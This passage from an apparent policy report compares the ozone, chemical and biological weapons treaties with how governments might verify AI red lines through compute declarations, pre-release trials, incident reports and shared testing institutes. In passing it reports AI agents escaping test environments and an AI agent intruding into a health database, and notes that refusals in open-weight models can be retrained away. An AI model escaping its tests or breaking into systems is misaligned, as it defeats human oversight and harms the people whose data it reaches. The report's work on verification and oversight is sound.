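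DeSombre found that DuPont, the largest CFC producer, stopped looking for most substitutes at the beginning of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when an international limit looked likely. In 1988, companies including DuPont and AT&T announced competitively priced alternatives for electronics and packaging. The treaty had in effect guaranteed them customers. Some substitutes still cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, but a US tax on CFCs, which rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 in 1995, reduced the price difference.

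A substitute for a dangerous AI model would be about as useful but lack the dangerous ability. Such a substitute looks feasible for biological weapons, because few customers need help with dangerous pathogens and developers can leave some material about them out of training. It is harder for cyberattacks, because a model that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. For loss of control, the substitute would be a highly capable system that people can reliably correct, and no developer has yet shown that it has one. A treaty could reward the first company to build such a system, but nobody knows how long that would take.

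Few companies make frontier models, just as few made CFCs, but their incentives differ. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that international regulation offered DuPont new and more profitable markets as CFCs were becoming less profitable. American companies also expected strict rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ones. About 500 producers and users accepted international controls in September 1986, before formal negotiations on the protocol began. American AI developers have less reason to fear federal law, and their existing products still attract enormous investment. The comparison is weakest for open-weight models, because people can copy or alter them without the kind of factory needed to make CFCs.

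**Measurable harm.** Benedick told the US Senate that, at the time of the negotiations, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. British scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, but most experts considered it an anomaly that might have natural causes. Scientists did not confirm that CFCs were responsible until March 1988, six months after the signing. Governments therefore accepted large costs to prevent a harm that was still largely theoretical. Today's governments know from the July incidents that AI agents can escape their test environments, but they do not know how likely an escape is to end in catastrophe.

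In 1987, officials could count tonnes of CFCs at the factory and the border, and chemists could estimate how much ozone each tonne would destroy. Regulators can also count the operations used to train an AI model, but they have no equivalent of ozone depletion potential to estimate the danger from that number. The number can be misleading. DeepSeek's V3 is a strong model, yet it fell well below the EU's threshold. A treaty could use computing power as a rough first filter, but its members would still have to test each model that passed through it.

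## Chemical and biological weapons: a ban with inspections and a ban without

Governments that agree to test AI models for dangerous abilities must also decide who may do the testing and what the testers may see. Governments have handled this question differently for biological and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors, while the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

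China, Japan, India, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and all 27 EU member states belong to both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, as do the United States and Russia. All seven parties have already accepted two red lines on weapons, and foreign inspectors for the chemical weapons ban. Those inspectors have done well with declared weapons but much worse with hidden ones.

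### A ban that nobody checks

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may not develop, make or stockpile germs and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. A vaccine laboratory may grow anthrax, so an inspector would have to judge the laboratory's purpose as well as its equipment. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

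The Soviet Union was one of the five. It helped to draft the convention, joined it and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had little idea of the programme's size until a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites and saw equipment that suggested weapons work, which their hosts denied. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

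Tens of thousands of people had worked on the Soviet biological weapons programme. A state can evidently hide even a programme that large for more than fifteen years if outsiders have no right to inspect it. But the 1991 visits to Soviet sites suggest that inspectors would often have found grounds for suspicion rather than proof, because much of the equipment for making biological weapons also has peaceful uses.

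In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. Their mandate called for measures that were reliable but also "as non-intrusive as possible" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). By July 2001 the chairman had a compromise text. *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims) reports that over 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks supported it as the basis for a final decision.

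On 25 July the United States rejected the text "even with changes", the Acronym Institute reported. Donald Mahley, who led the American delegation, argued that the protocol would not make compliance easier to verify and would do little to deter countries that wanted biological weapons. The United States also feared that inspections would expose the secrets of its companies and biodefence laboratories. Negotiators could not easily have met both objections, because inspections strict enough to detect more violations would also have exposed more secrets. Brugger reported in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* that the United States proposed ending the negotiations altogether in December, and that members suspended their conference amid the uproar.

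Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, disputes that the United States was the main cause, arguing that the talks would have deadlocked anyway because some states had wanted to weaken the convention all along. He may be right about those states, but they had not yet blocked the text when the United States did. The other governments could also have adopted the protocol among themselves, as the sponsors of the landmine ban had done four years earlier. They did not, probably because they saw little appeal in inspections that left out the world's largest biotechnology industry.

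Members are still trying to strengthen the convention. In 2024 many wanted a special conference to adopt two modest mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for international assistance. Russia's objection stopped the plan because decisions require consensus, according to CBW Events, which reports on the convention's meetings. A working group under Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, has until December 2026 to finish its report, and the draft was in its seventh revision by 27 August 2026 (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026).

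### How inspectors check chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows or forbids a chemical according to its purpose, but unlike the biological ban, it adds measurable quantities. Members declare any weapons they have and the factories that make or use certain chemicals, and OPCW inspectors visit to check the declarations. OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* describes three lists, called schedules, and a fourth group of unlisted chemicals. *Thresholds*, published by India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), lists the thresholds for inspection.

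| Group | Example | Declare a plant above | Inspect a plant above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few or no peaceful uses | Ricin | Any production, with small exceptions; no country may make more than one tonne a year or hold more than one tonne | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2: some commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | A tenth of the inspection threshold | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical |
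| Schedule 3: wide commercial uses | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes a year |

By July 2023 the eight countries that had declared stockpiles had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes, according to the NACWC. India was one of them. Another, which the OPCW does not name, was probably South Korea, according to NDTV. India had promised Pakistan in 1992 that it would never acquire chemical weapons, but it declared a stockpile in 1997, when the convention required it to. Fourteen countries also declared 97 weapons factories. By the end of 2018 they had destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use, the United Nations reported. By September 2019 the OPCW had carried out 3,259 inspections of weapons and weapons sites.

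Inspectors now do much of their routine work at industrial plants. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) lists plans for 200 industrial inspections in 2025, 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027. Members have declared thousands of plants, so inspectors visit only a small share each year.

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention also allows any member to demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote, in which neither the accuser nor the accused takes part. The host may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can also keep the inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, while they watch the vehicles that leave.

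No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, and the power deters less the longer it goes unused. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes. Governments may fear that an inspection will find nothing and clear a guilty state, or that the accused state will demand one in return.

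### What the inspectors missed

Syria joined the convention in 2013, soon after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed at least 1,144 people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation destroyed them. The OPCW repeatedly reported that the declaration was incomplete, and in several cases it found that Syria's armed forces had used chemical weapons. But the team it set up in 2018 to identify attackers could not enter the country until February 2025, two months after Bashar al-Assad's government fell.

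Syria had declared 26 chemical weapons sites. The OPCW has information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved in the weapons programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Inspectors found undeclared weapons in May 2026 and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. The new government has also declared a production facility and two storage facilities that Assad had hidden.

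For eleven years, inspectors knew that the declaration was incomplete but could not find what was missing. The outcome was still better than in the Soviet case, because the inspectors removed a large arsenal in the middle of a war and other governments had an official finding to act on. In 2021 members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation, but neither the inspections nor the suspension made Assad reveal the rest. Members restored those rights in July 2026.

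Attackers have also used chemical weapons in Iraq, Malaysia and Britain. In a November 2026 statement published by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, the British government called Russia the gravest threat to the convention. It accused Russia of poisoning people with nerve agents and of using riot control agents in Ukraine. The convention allows police to use riot control agents but bans their use as a method of warfare. There is some independent evidence of their use in Ukraine. Two laboratories chosen by the OPCW separately found the riot control agent CS in Ukrainian samples, but they did not establish who had used it.

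The OPCW has weaknesses that an AI treaty could avoid. It can open an investigation only if a member asks for one. Only 131 of its 193 members have comprehensive national laws to carry out the convention. In October 2025 several governments were so late with their contributions that the OPCW used up its reserve fund, which covers about five weeks of work at best.

China and Japan have a long dispute under the convention over chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War and has to destroy. By October 2025 the two countries had recovered 170,762 items, and inspectors had verified the destruction of 133,659 of them. Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026) reported China's complaint that Japan has missed four deadlines and may miss the next one in 2027. Yet the work has continued through the two countries'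 quarrel over Taiwan, and both governments accept the inspectors' count. China and Japan could probably accept a shared inspectorate for AI too, provided it measured something as clearly defined as the number of shells destroyed.

### What an AI inspector could observe

A chemical weapons inspector can take a sample, but an inspector checking an AI red line has to rely on computer records, test results and information from people. How much an inspector can learn from these depends on how the red line is worded.

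| Red line | What an inspector could observe | When | Whose permission the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-based: nobody may use AI to develop a biological weapon | Chat logs, laboratory orders, the weapon itself | During the attempt or afterwards | The developer's or a court's for the logs; the local government's for the laboratory |
| Behaviour-based: no AI system may break into computers | The system's conduct in a simulated network; server logs after a real intrusion | Before release, and after an incident | The developer's for the test; the victim's for its own logs |
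| Capability-based: nobody may release a model that substantially helps novices make a weapon | Results of trials with people; training records | Before release | The developer's, and probably its government's |

One advantage of the behaviour-based line is that a victim can supply evidence without the developer's consent, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Use-based lines are the hardest to check when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, because no company keeps a log.

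AI shares features with both kinds of weapon. Training a frontier model is a large industrial operation, like making chemicals by the tonne, so inspectors have a fair chance of finding it. A finished model is more like a germ, because it is easy to hide and can be copied any number of times.

### Reports on large training runs

Inspectors of training runs would face two tasks, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They would have to check that developers describe their declared computing truthfully, and that nobody has undeclared computing. In Syria the OPCW largely managed the first and failed at the second. The paper describes six ways to check, which could back each other up:

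- security features inside AI chips that record what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Inspectors would combine the sensor readings with a partial rerun of the training. A developer declares its data and code, and inspectors rerun a few randomly chosen stretches on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the declared run is probably genuine. The inspectors then compare the computing that the declared run needed with the total implied by the power readings. A large difference would mean the chips had also been doing something else.

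Baker and colleagues judge that states could become confident in such checks, but that cheats could probably get around the technical ones until researchers solve several open problems. Whistleblowers and interviews need far less preparation. The Soviet case supports using human sources, since a defector exposed what satellites and diplomats had not, but it also shows that governments might have to wait a long time for a defector.

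All of this applies to thousands of advanced chips working for months. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A run of 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, would then need:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds × 90 days) ≈ 3,200 chips for 90 days

A data centre of that size is hard to keep completely secret. Retraining an open-weight model to remove its refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computing power, and Baker and colleagues do not claim their methods would detect such small-scale work. They see this partly as a benefit, because it keeps inspectors away from ordinary computer users.

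The EU and South Korea could reconcile their computing thresholds by following the rules for chemical plants. India's chemical weapons authority notes that plants generally become open to inspection at ten times the level at which they must be declared, and South Korea's computing threshold is ten times the EU's. Developers could declare every training run above the EU's 10^25 operations and accept inspectors above South Korea's 10^26, so both governments could keep their thresholds. But DeepSeek's V3 was trained with less computing than either threshold, so the seven would also need an equivalent of the inspections at plants that produce unlisted chemicals. They could inspect any data centre large enough for a prohibited run, whatever its owner says it is for.

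### Testing a model before release

Suppose a treaty forbids releasing models that substantially help novices make a biological weapon. Researchers cannot let volunteers make a pathogen, so they test them on a harmless task that needs similar skills. Of fifty volunteers working without the model, five (10%) succeed. Of another fifty working with it, ten (20%) succeed, which is double the rate.

The standard error measures how much the gap between the groups would typically vary by chance if researchers repeated the trial:

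standard error = √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 50 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 50) = √0.005 ≈ 0.071

gap ÷ standard error = 0.10 ÷ 0.071 ≈ 1.4

Scientists usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out chance. If the model made no difference, a gap of 1.4 standard errors or more in either direction would occur in roughly one trial in six. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points. A developer's government could fairly say that nobody had shown an effect, and a neighbouring government could also fairly reply that the model might add 24 points.

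With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, the gap would be exactly two standard errors. But the measured rates would vary from trial to trial, so even if the true gap was ten points, a trial of that size would find a gap of less than two standard errors about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap, researchers would need about 200 people in each group. If the model raised the success rate only from 10% to 15%, they would need nearly 700 in each.

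The treaty would also have to specify whether regulators must show that a model is dangerous or the developer must show that it adds less than, say, five points. The trial of 100 people shows neither, so the model could go on sale under the first rule but not the second. Under the second rule, even the developer of a model that added nothing would need about 450 people in each group for an 80% chance of passing, at the usual 95% confidence. Trials of this size are expensive and, as Anthropic found, too slow to keep up with new models. Developers would press for the first rule, but the second would give them a reason to pay for good trials.

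Even with a larger sample, the stand-in task may be easier than the real one, and a model that barely helps novices may help trained biologists a great deal. Inspectors must also know that the model they tested is the one on sale, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats as a separate problem. A tester can record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and later compare it with the version that customers use, but the developer has to allow the comparison on its own servers.

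### Incident reports

Incident reports reveal problems that tests failed to predict, but only if the developer notices the incident and admits it. A procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention could help with getting incidents admitted. A member can ask the Executive Council to obtain an explanation from another member. The Council must pass the question on within 24 hours, and the other government has ten days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Council can call in experts to write a factual report. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania used the convention's article on clarification to question Sudan about reported chemical attacks. Sudan replied, but a year later Britain was still calling on it to complete a credible investigation.

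If an AI treaty had included a similar clause and the United States had been a member, Australia could have asked for an explanation of how an OpenAI agent got into its health database. Asking a question is much easier for a government than requesting a challenge inspection, so governments would be more likely to do it. The clause would work best alongside sources that the developer doesn't control, such as victims' server logs and the confidential reporting channels that signatories of the Paris Call promised.

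### Who could run the tests, and who could stop a release

Nine countries and the EU already cooperate on methods for testing AI. They founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. UK AISI (2026), Britain's institute, lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Four of the seven powers in this report, China, India, Brazil and Mexico, are not members, although India has its own institute. Members met in Seoul in 2026 to compare methods. The American institute, CAISI (2026), says it will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests".

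Three of the seven belong to the network, and of these only the EU can fine a company that refuses to withdraw a model. Companies do not need approval from any member of the network before they release a model. The OPCW similarly cannot close a chemical plant; it reports what it finds, and governments decide what to do. The seven could divide the work in the same way. A joint body would test models, and national authorities would promise in advance to keep any model that fails off their markets.

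A joint body would also make it easier to recruit enough people. One institute would struggle to recruit 200 people per group, but four institutes could each run the trial with 50 per group and combine their results. They would have to use the same task, model version and scoring rules, which the Paris Call's planned common evaluation framework might allow.

Governments that distrust each other's scientists could copy how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) uses laboratories. Laboratories qualify by taking proficiency tests, and two of them analyse the same sample independently. In a trial test on biological toxins that ended in March 2025, 23 of 28 laboratories got the maximum score. AI institutes could qualify by examining a model whose abilities the organisers already knew. A disputed Chinese model could then go to one institute in China and another in Japan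 or India. If the two agreed, each government would have reason to believe the result.
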